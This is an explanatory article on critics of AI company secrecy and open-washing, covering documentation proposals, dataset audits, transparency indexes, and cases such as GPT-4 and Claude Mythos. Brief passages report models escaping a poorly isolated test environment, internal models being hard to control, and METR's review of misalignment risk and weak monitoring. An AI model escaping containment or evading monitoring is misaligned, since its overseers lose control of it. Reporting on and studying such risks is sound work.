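# AI ethics scholars on secrecy justified by safety and on open-washing

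## What do the critics want AI companies to disclose, and how much is disclosed?

AI ethics is the study of the harms that artificial intelligence systems cause and of who can prevent them. To check whether a system treats one group of people worse than another, or whether a company trained it on private or illegal material, researchers need to know something about how the company built it. Since about 2018, scholars in the field have asked the makers of AI models to publish records of what goes into them. As the models became commercial products, these scholars began to complain that many of the largest companies disclose too little for outsiders to check their claims.

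The most prominent critics include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute; and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now. Companies reply that some of the information critics want disclosed would help criminals and some would help competitors.

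### The parts of a model

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Its developer can publish or withhold each part separately, and each published part lets outsiders check something different.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images or other material from which the model learns | Whose words and pictures went in, whether private, copyrighted or abusive material is among them, and whether the model saw its test questions beforehand |
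| Code | The programs that clean the data, train the model and run it | What the developer filtered out, and whether another team can repeat the training |
| Weights | The numbers the model has learned in training, without which it cannot run | How the model behaves under any test, on the outsider's own machines |
| Fine-tuning data | The examples and human ratings behind the further training that adapts a finished model to a task or style of answer | Which answers the developer rewarded, and whose judgement decided |
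| Documentation | Written accounts of the data, the model and the tests | Whether the developer tested for a given problem, and how |
| Labour and energy records | Pay and conditions of the people who wrote or rated examples; hardware, electricity and water | What the model cost workers and the environment |

Many companies offer only API access, which lets outsiders send questions to a model on its owner's servers and study the answers, but does not give them the weights. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) explained why studying a model's behaviour cannot uncover every bias. Auditors usually rely on automatic tools to score thousands of answers, and these tools are themselves biased. One common toxicity scorer, for example, rates text as more toxic merely because it mentions a marginalised group.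 Auditors also have to decide in advance which groups to test for, so they miss any that nobody thought of.

Weights allow heavier testing, but they are long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them where a behaviour came from. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, call them the most inscrutable element of a system. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever else its owner withholds. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) objects to the common use of "open weights" and "open source" as synonyms, because weights alone do not make a system transparent or reproducible. At least some developers can publish the rest. The same paper lists the language models of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and Boltz-1, a biology model from MIT whose makers also released the training data.

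### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

The earliest proposals were for documentation. In 2018 Bender and Batya Friedman suggested that every collection of language data should come with a data statement describing why the collectors chose the texts, which variety of a language they contain, who wrote or spoke them, and who labelled them. A speech recogniser trained on young speakers from one region may fail for old speakers from another, and a buyer who has the data statement can anticipate this.

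Gebru and six colleagues made a broader proposal the same year in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Their datasheet is a set of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints many of them, including "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" Others concern how many items the dataset holds, whether it is a sample of a larger set and, if so, how representative it is, and how much the collectors paid any crowdworkers. Gebru and colleagues advise dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting data, since a question that is awkward to answer may be a reason to collect the data differently.

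When machine translation researchers tried to have experts fill in datasheets for datasets that other people had made, the researchers dropped many of the questions about collection and all of those about cleaning. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) explains that an outside expert is unlikely to have this information unless the dataset's creator has released it. A datasheet is therefore largely a demand on the creator, and its quality depends on how candid the creator is.

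Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues extended the idea from data to finished models in 2019. Their model card is a short document that states what a model is for, what people should not use it for, and how well it performs, with separate results for different groups of people so that a good average cannot hide a poor result for one group. The format caught on, and Free Systems has a project called *Model Cards* that turns these documents into trading cards for comparison. It covers 2026 models from several of the leading American laboratories, and Free Systems invites readers to look for the gaps.

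### Why undocumented data worried the critics

"Stochastic Parrots" applied the argument to language models when their training data was growing very fast. Google's BERT, from 2019, was trained on 16 gigabytes of text, and OpenAI's GPT-3, a year later, on 570. Bender and colleagues pointed out that more web text is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI had gathered the data for GPT-2 from pages linked by users of the forum Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the data involves further choices. The makers of another large dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which will have removed pages that gay and transgender people wrote for one another as well as pornography.

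A model picks up slants in its training data, and these may harm people. Tracing the harm to its source requires a record of what the developer collected and removed. Bender and colleagues call it "documentation debt" when a dataset has no such record and has become too big to document afterwards, and they conclude that "undocumented training data perpetuates harm without recourse". They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more data than the budget can cover. They faced the problem in their own paper. OpenAI had not made GPT-3's training data openly available, so they cited an examination of GPT-2's, which had found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums.

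The argument supports documenting datasets better than it supports keeping them small. Documentation can help trace a model's answer to its source but doesn't guarantee success, since an answer rarely has a single source. Applied strictly, the remedy would have ruled out most of the large models now in use.

Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after it asked the employees who had co-written the "stochastic parrots" paper to withdraw it or remove their names. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. The published version lists four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), credit Margaret Mitchell and three other colleagues whom the paper leaves out.

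### A dataset that outsiders could open: LAION

The image datasets of LAION, a German nonprofit, most clearly show what access to training data makes possible. LAION-400M, from 2021, contains 400 million image-caption pairs drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION publishes the captions and the images' web addresses, but not the images. It selected pairs whose captions fit their images by using CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures this fit. OpenAI had trained CLIP on its own dataset, WebImageText, which it did not release.

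Within months of LAION-400M's release, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found images and captions of rape, pornography, racist slurs and malign stereotypes in it. A later audit by Birhane and others, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), covered LAION-2B-en, a successor with about two billion English image-caption pairs, and cites a finding that nearly 30% of it, about 700 million pairs, are duplicates. Other teams searched the captions for hate speech or counted which occupations appear with which gender. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (October 2025) annotated all of LAION-400M rather than a sample, to compare its biases with those of models trained on it.

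That last project qualifies the warning about documentation debt. Four years after publication, outsiders with better tools could describe the contents of a dataset that nobody could look through by hand. But they needed access to the data to do this, and they could not recover what only the dataset's makers knew.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have run these audits on WebImageText, because counting duplicates and searching for slurs both require the full list of items. A researcher with API access can show that an image generator draws criminals with dark skin, but cannot tell whether the data, the fine-tuning or a filter is responsible, or how many pictures of what kind contributed to the result. Among the text-to-image systems that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined, only Stable Diffusion, whose makers trained it on LAION data, allowed this kind of scrutiny.

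A public list of web addresses, however, is as useful to someone looking for the worst material as it is to an auditor. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that links in LAION-5B, the full collection to which LAION-2B-en belongs, had led to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the following year, but it could not recall the copies that others had already downloaded. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concede that data that may contain such images should be assessed behind closed doors before any release, but they add that this does not excuse a company that sells a finished product from disclosing its data. The LAION case supports both points, because publishing the dataset spread the links but also allowed the public to learn that they were there.

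### How much companies disclose now

The most systematic measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. Foundation models are large models adaptable to many uses, and language models are the main example. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself; and 36 concern its use and effects. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

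The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six more from public sources, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two team members independently scored every item and agreed in 89.4% of cases. Each company could then reply before the scores became final.

The thirteen companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about the things that datasheets were meant to record. They earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter, and eight earned none. They averaged 25% for data on how people use the models, 26% for computing power and energy, and 31% for how they acquired their data. Ten companies published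 none of the key figures on environmental impact.

Twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four assessed the risks before release and reported the results at launch. None disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports scores on, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well through ability or by memorizing the test material. Wan and colleagues found that even model cards often lack basic facts such as the model's size and architecture.

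The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. The comparison is loose, because the team raised its standards for 2025 and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), companies averaged 20% on data, 17% on labour and 17% on computing power, under different questions. Changes at individual companies are better evidence. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and now rank last and second to last. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in the past year. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Fewer companies also took part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation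 Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted submitted reports in 2024, and 30% in 2025.

IBM's score is strong evidence that a business can disclose this much, though IBM sells to other firms, which have reason to ask what they are buying. Companies that publish their models' weights don't necessarily disclose the rest. Among those that do publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are far better known, averaged about 30. More recently, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of how the developer put its training data together.

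Some companies explained why they withheld information. For 27 of the 100 items, the reason given in Anthropic's entry is that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects a competitive advantage. Google gave both commercial and security reasons. It wrote that exact figures for computing power could give competitors an idea of its methods and could also "help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach", and it warned that attackers might plant false material in its data if they knew the sources. Yet both companies disclosed enough to earn the point on how they protect their weights from theft, where one might have expected security concerns to be strongest.

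Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticized the 2023 edition of the index because it "does not open up individual data points for scrutiny or contestation", whereas anyone can challenge an entry in their own survey of open models. The 2025 procedure partly answers this objection. Wan and colleagues publish a scored report on each company, and companies' replies raised their scores by nearly ten points on average. But outside researchers have no comparable way to contest a score they think is too generous. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored roughly twice as high as those for which the team had to search for information, partly because a company can use its report to disclose things for the first time. A low score may therefore reflect a refusal to take part as well as a policy of secrecy. Neither problem weakens the finding on training data, since even most of the companies that cooperated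 disclosed almost nothing about its properties.

The critics draw two complaints from this record. The first, about secrecy justified by safety, is that companies withhold models, or information about them, because they say disclosure would be dangerous, and so avoid questions about the harm their products already do. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave safety as one of its reasons for withholding information. The second complaint, about open-washing, is that companies claim credit for openness, usually by publishing weights, while withholding the information needed for scrutiny, above all about training data.

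## Is safety a reason for secrecy or a pretext?

Critics who call safety a pretext make several separate claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think companies invoke safety mostly to obscure the harms their products already cause and to limit the legal exposure that disclosing their training data would bring. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, a paper on the economics of open AI, accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of inconsistency for treating models as too capable to release openly and then selling access to them. They and Gebru also regard warnings of danger as marketing, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful. Khlaaf objects that when a company withholds a model because of its dangers, outsiders cannot test whether those dangers are real. Bender considers withholding documentation itself a safety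 failure.

### GPT-2 and the words "too dangerous"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million web pages. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. People often recall that OpenAI called GPT-2 "too dangerous" to release, and Widder and colleagues quote those two words as the company's own, but the words appear in neither the announcement nor the tweet their paper cites for them.

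OpenAI also expected others to rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. One student, Connor Leahy, rebuilt it by June and decided not to publish his version after talking to the company. Two students at Brown University published theirs in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' post *OpenGPT-2* argued that so many people could replicate the model that releasing it was a reasonable step towards countering abuse. The students also had to build a substitute for the training data. People were still downloading that dataset nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

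OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, after publishing two intermediate sizes and giving research partners early access. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, including for white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

The delay did not stop anyone who was able to copy the model, but that doesn't show the warning was insincere. OpenAI had no commercial product to protect in February 2019, it gave outside researchers the full model to study, and it reversed its decision within nine months. The lack of known misuse doesn't settle whether the danger was real, because most people had only the smaller versions for most of that time. GPT-2 is a poor example of safety used as a pretext, though OpenAI did overestimate how much time secrecy would gain.

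### GPT-4: competition came first

By March 2023 OpenAI was a commercial company with billions of dollars in investment, mostly from Microsoft. In one sentence, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reason for giving no further details of GPT-4's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI promised to share more with third parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

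Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for secrecy about GPT-4 (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He expected this to change as models became more capable of harm. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reported that Sutskever told Fortune much the same.

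Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quotes Bender accusing the company of "willfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies" while proclaiming that it worked for humanity's benefit. One such strategy is documenting training data, which Bender had urged since 2018. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, told Vincent that he would not trust a self-driving car trained without snow, and that people deciding where to use GPT-4 needed to know about similar gaps in its training data. Sutskever conceded that there was "merit" in letting more people study models, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose.

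OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 as soon as it announced the model. Widder and colleagues find this practice inconsistent. They accept that worries about open models are justified, partly because people can fine-tune these models cheaply, but they ask why renting a similar model from Microsoft or Google should be any less dangerous.

A company can consistently sell API access to a model whose weights it thinks too risky to publish. When it runs the model on its own servers, it can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close an abuser's account and correct a fault for everyone at once. Once it has released the weights, it can do none of these things, and a user can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Sutskever relied on this difference when he told Fortune that OpenAI's terms forbade malicious uses and that the company had procedures to detect them. How much safer this makes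 the public depends on how well the monitoring works, which outsiders can rarely check. The argument also covers only the weights, since OpenAI could have described GPT-4's training data without giving up any control over the model.

### What lawsuits revealed about motive

Lawsuits have since produced better evidence of companies' reasoning. When Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued it, the company responded in March 2024 by publishing some of its early emails. In one from January 2016, Sutskever told Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever was discussing an article's warning that open publication could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI.

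Sutskever made the safety argument in a private email three years before GPT-2, which weakens the theory that OpenAI invented it to protect its products. But the email also reflects badly on OpenAI, because the founders were promising openness in public while privately expecting to abandon it. In it, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

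In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) doubted that competition and safety were the only reasons for secrecy and suspected a legal motive as well, since hiding the data also made it harder for people to sue over the use of their work. Artists were then suing Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on the public LAION-5B dataset, which they could search for their own pictures. Nobody could search OpenAI's books in the same way. According to Gizmodo's *GPT-4 Is a Giant Black Box*, 16% of the training data for the earlier GPT-3 came from two collections that the company identified only as "Books1" and "Books2". When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that GPT-4's data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply.

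A suit that authors filed against Anthropic in 2024 showed how much money could be at stake. The case revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but refused to extend that protection to the pirated copies Anthropic kept in a permanent library. The company settled that year for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book covered.

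The settlement does not prove that Anthropic kept quiet about its sources for fear of being sued. The company has usually said that it withholds information because the information is proprietary. But Liesenfeld and Dingemanse were right when they said in 2024 that disclosure would bring considerable legal exposure.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a warning that outsiders could partly test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about 40 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

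Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (how often a tool reports a flaw that isn't there). Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, but that figure means little unless readers know how many false alarms came with it and how many of the flaws existing tools would have caught. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image, while its real effect was to make it harder for outside experts to check the company's claims.

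Other security experts disagreed about the decision. Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained in The New York Times' *Is Anthropic’s new AI really that scary?* (2026) of "very bold claims that we can't assess". Gary McGraw, a veteran of the field, thought hoarding such a tool left the real problem unsolved, since defenders needed it too. Cisco, which had used Mythos, considered it significantly more powerful than existing systems in certain areas. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such risks, admitted the company did not know the best way to release such a model.

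Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (a program that uses the flaw). Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend among earlier models (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because some of the published results came from an early version of Mythos.

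The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than those tools. Even so, both the curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare thought Mythos produced few false positives.

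Khlaaf was therefore right about what was missing. Settling the half of Anthropic's claim that remains open would take a comparison with existing tools, and scattered reports from partners are no substitute for a false-positive rate. The other half has held up. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps. So restricted access did allow some independent testing, but only by testers Anthropic had let in.

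In June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A critic could see this as proof that the danger had never been serious. A company would also release a model this way if it wanted to give defenders a head start and could control the model through an API.

### Does fear sell?

Gebru argued on the American news programme Democracy Now! (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026) that technology leaders are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" so that they can regulate themselves and escape liability under existing law. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies in September as trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments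 that their models were not unacceptably risky. The same week, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first.

Gebru's best example is an incident that the press treated as an AI escaping control. She described it to The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, in an interview reprinted by Eastmoney as *“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit software flaws, then tested them in an environment that wasn't properly isolated from the internet. Gebru thinks the models did what they were trained to do, and that the story of a superpowerful runaway AI drew attention away from the company's poor security. Even if she is right, a model that can exploit such a lapse may still be dangerous.

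Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Employees were thus more worried in private than their companies were in public, which one would not expect if the warnings were only marketing. Gebru gives such testimony no weight. She told The Paper that people who leave these companies with warnings should publish their data and code for other scientists to review, and that many of them hold a quasi-religious belief in the coming of superhuman AI.

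Private fear counts against the charge of bad faith, but it does not establish the danger, because sincere people can be wrong. A company may also profit from a true warning, as a seller of locks does from news of burglaries. Testing the model is the way to find out whether the warning is true, so Epoch's study of Mythos is better evidence about the danger than any account of Anthropic's motives could be.

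### Attack methods and data sources

Safety justifies some of what companies withhold much better than the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

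Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so users have to move to different cryptography. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027, and before then a published method could help attackers against anyone who had not yet moved. Anthropic did publish when the danger was lower. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. The December statement also does not read like an advertisement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes it as part of an effort with the government to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

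Khlaaf's problem remains, however, because the public cannot check the reassurance any more than it could check an alarm. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a commentary on the July attacks, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. Verifying a method that only speeds up an attack may require a formal proof and experts to read it. In principle, a company could demonstrate a complete attack without revealing its method if it broke test keys chosen by outsiders, but this would reveal which system was weak. The joint statement does not name the affected systems or say how badly the weaknesses damage them. The secrecy about dates is harder to justify, because a date would be of little help in breaking a code but would show how long the companies and the government had known about the weaknesses.

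Information about training data is even less like an attack method. Knowing that a company used news archives, Reddit or pirated books does not help anyone break into a computer. Google worries that attackers might plant false material, which is a reason to be careful about naming sources it will collect from again. Abusive images are a reason to let auditors inspect a dataset privately before anyone publishes it. Neither is a reason to withhold a general description. Sutskever's forecast to Fortune that companies would need to limit information about how they create very capable models is a better argument for secrecy, because a precise recipe for selecting and mixing data could help a hostile group build its own. But this would not justify withholding the names of the main sources, what the people who rated answers were paid or how much electricity training used. Nor would it justify withholding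 a false-positive rate, which Anthropic could have published without giving anyone access to Mythos.

### Who should check what the public cannot see?

If some information has to stay secret, someone other than the company could still examine it. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took this view of GPT-4 in 2023. She told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons to withhold details, but that individual companies should not make such decisions and independent third parties should have a larger role.

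The best-known of these third parties is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Gebru told The Paper that METR is not independent. She said its funders are effective altruists, members of a movement that worries a lot about the risk of AI destroying humanity, and include Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. She added that the staff of METR and the AI laboratories belong to the same social circle, in which people live together and marry one another. She did not consider METR's earlier work on runaway models a real audit, and wanted experienced cybersecurity experts to examine the companies' practices instead.

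METR's review, published ten days after the interview appeared, does not seem to favour Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

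That last finding supports the critics on secrecy, although the review weakens Gebru's case against METR. Anthropic's redactions had made its safeguards look better than they were, and the public learned this only because an outsider had seen the full version. Shared funders and friends may still affect which questions an evaluator asks. METR was examining whether models might turn against their makers, and an author could not learn from its review whether Anthropic had used a pirated book, nor could a hospital learn whether a model treats some patients worse than others.

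The terms of access leave the companies with some control. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators, including METR, that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

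## How open are the models that companies call open?

Publishing a model's weights seems to answer the complaint about secrecy, because anyone with enough computing power can then download, test and alter the model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, checked what else companies that publish weights release. Their 2024 survey covers 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers call them open, with OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed models for comparison.

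### Fourteen judgements about each model

The survey rates text generators on 14 dimensions. Five concern the availability of the source code, the training data, the weights before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data and the weights after fine-tuning. Six concern documentation: notes on the code, a description of the model's architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet. The last three concern access and licensing: an installable software package, an API and the licence. On each dimension, a model scores 1 if it is open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed. Some dimensions are different for image generators and cover, for example, whether the makers say if they watermark the pictures.

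They demonstrate the method on two models billed as open source: BloomZ, from a research collaboration called BigScience, and Meta's Llama 2. BigScience published the code for training, fine-tuning and running its model, while Meta published only scripts for running Llama 2. BigScience also described its training data in great detail, whereas Meta described its data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and said none came from its own products. For fine-tuning, BigScience used a documented collection of prompts, and Meta used more than a million human comparisons between answers, which it did not release. Both offer their weights, though Meta makes people request access first.

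The documentation for BloomZ and Llama 2 differs as much. BigScience's researchers wrote several peer-reviewed papers, including an estimate of the carbon emissions from training, and supplied a datasheet. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found no peer-reviewed paper on Llama 2 and no datasheet, and its model card gave no details of the training data. The two models are most alike in access and licensing. Neither is available as a package, and both licences restrict harmful uses. BloomZ's licence requires users to disclose that a machine wrote the text, whereas Llama 2's only forbids them to pass it off as human writing. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that Llama 2 is open-weight at best and closed in almost every other respect.

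OLMo Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, BloomZ, and AmberChat from the LLM360 group top the full ranking. Roughly the bottom third offer little besides weights, and some of these are barely more open than ChatGPT. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all rank low. So do many smaller developers that fine-tuned a model from Meta or Mistral, because they cannot disclose details those companies never gave them.

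Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call the usual way of launching these models "release by blogpost". A company announces an "open source" model on its website with test scores it chose itself, and publishes no peer-reviewed account of how it built the model. News outlets then repeat the label, as Wired and Fortune did with Llama 3. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call this practice little more than pseudoscience, which is too harsh a judgment of blog posts, since a company can also use one to announce a well-documented model. Their scoring also puts new models at a disadvantage, because a model can hardly earn the point for a peer-reviewed paper in its first months.

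### Why the weighting matters

An invented example shows how the 14 judgements become a score. Suppose a company releases a model called Heron, which is easy to download and use but comes with no data. A university releases a model called Wren with all its data, but the licence is restrictive and users must fill in a form before downloading the weights.

| Group | Dimension | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
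| Availability | Source code | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Training data | 0 | 1 |
| | Weights before fine-tuning | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Fine-tuning data | 0 | 1 |
| | Weights after fine-tuning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Documentation | Notes on the code | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Architecture | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Preprint | 1 | 1 |
| | Peer-reviewed paper | 0 | 0 |
| | Model card | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Datasheet | 0 | 1 |
| Access and licensing | Package | 1 | 0 |
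| | API | 1 | 0 |
| | Licence | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **out of 14** | **9** | **8** |

Heron scores 64% and Wren 57%. If the two kinds of data count three times as much as everything else, the maximum rises from 14 to 18 points. Heron still has 9 points, which is now 50%, while Wren has 12, or 67%. A regulator that called every model above 60% open would classify only Heron as open under the first weighting and only Wren under the second, although neither developer had published anything more.

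Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reject a single test of whether a model is open. In their survey, almost half of the text generators look open if only the model weights count, but only a handful do if only the fine-tuning data counts. They expect companies to lobby for whichever test is easiest to pass. They counted all 14 dimensions equally for simplicity, but say that someone who needs to know what is in the data might reasonably weight them differently.

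Equal weighting favours companies that hide their data, because a developer could withhold its training data, its fine-tuning data and the datasheet and still score 11 out of 14. The survey is also least thorough on data, as its authors admit. They say that even the most open developers described their data instead of sharing it, sometimes because of licences, and that these descriptions often give little detail about how the developer processed it. The individual judgements are therefore more useful than the total, particularly to anyone who shares the critics' concern with training data.

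### The survey's successor

In February 2025 the same two researchers launched the European Open Source AI Index for people who do not want to read an enormous table (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025). It has 15 features instead of 14, still in three groups, and lets users filter the models and compare them side by side. Two months later they also began sorting models into three performance classes. By August 2026 the main list had more than 120 entries.

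The models near the top of the index are YuLan-Mini from a Chinese university, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, a new version of OLMo, and BloomZ, which has kept its place. Several of the leading entries are recent, although in 2024 the researchers feared that efforts to build fully open models were declining. Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen, Cohere's Command A and xAI's Grok 2 are near the bottom. Lumo, an assistant from the encrypted email company Proton, is last. The index lists Lumo's underlying model as "undisclosed", and its news page accuses Proton of setting a new record in open-washing.

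A model's maker is a poor guide to its rank in this index. Meta's speech recogniser Omnilingual ASR and OpenAI's Whisper are among the more open entries, but the Llama models that Meta promoted hardest rank low. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but its Granite models are somewhat below the middle in this index. The transparency index covers many kinds of information, including energy and how people use a model, whereas this index concentrates on the model's parts and the papers that describe them. Google's BERT, from 2018, is in the upper third, although an article on the site calls it the "original sin" of open-washing. Most companies that have since called their models open have disclosed less.

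### What openness cannot provide

Better disclosure would not satisfy all the critics. In "Open (For Business)", Widder and colleagues ask whether even genuine openness gives anyone outside the largest companies real power over AI. They say they take no position on whether openness is good or bad in general. They wrote the paper because many of the loudest calls to exempt open source AI from regulation came from the companies that open source AI was supposed to challenge.

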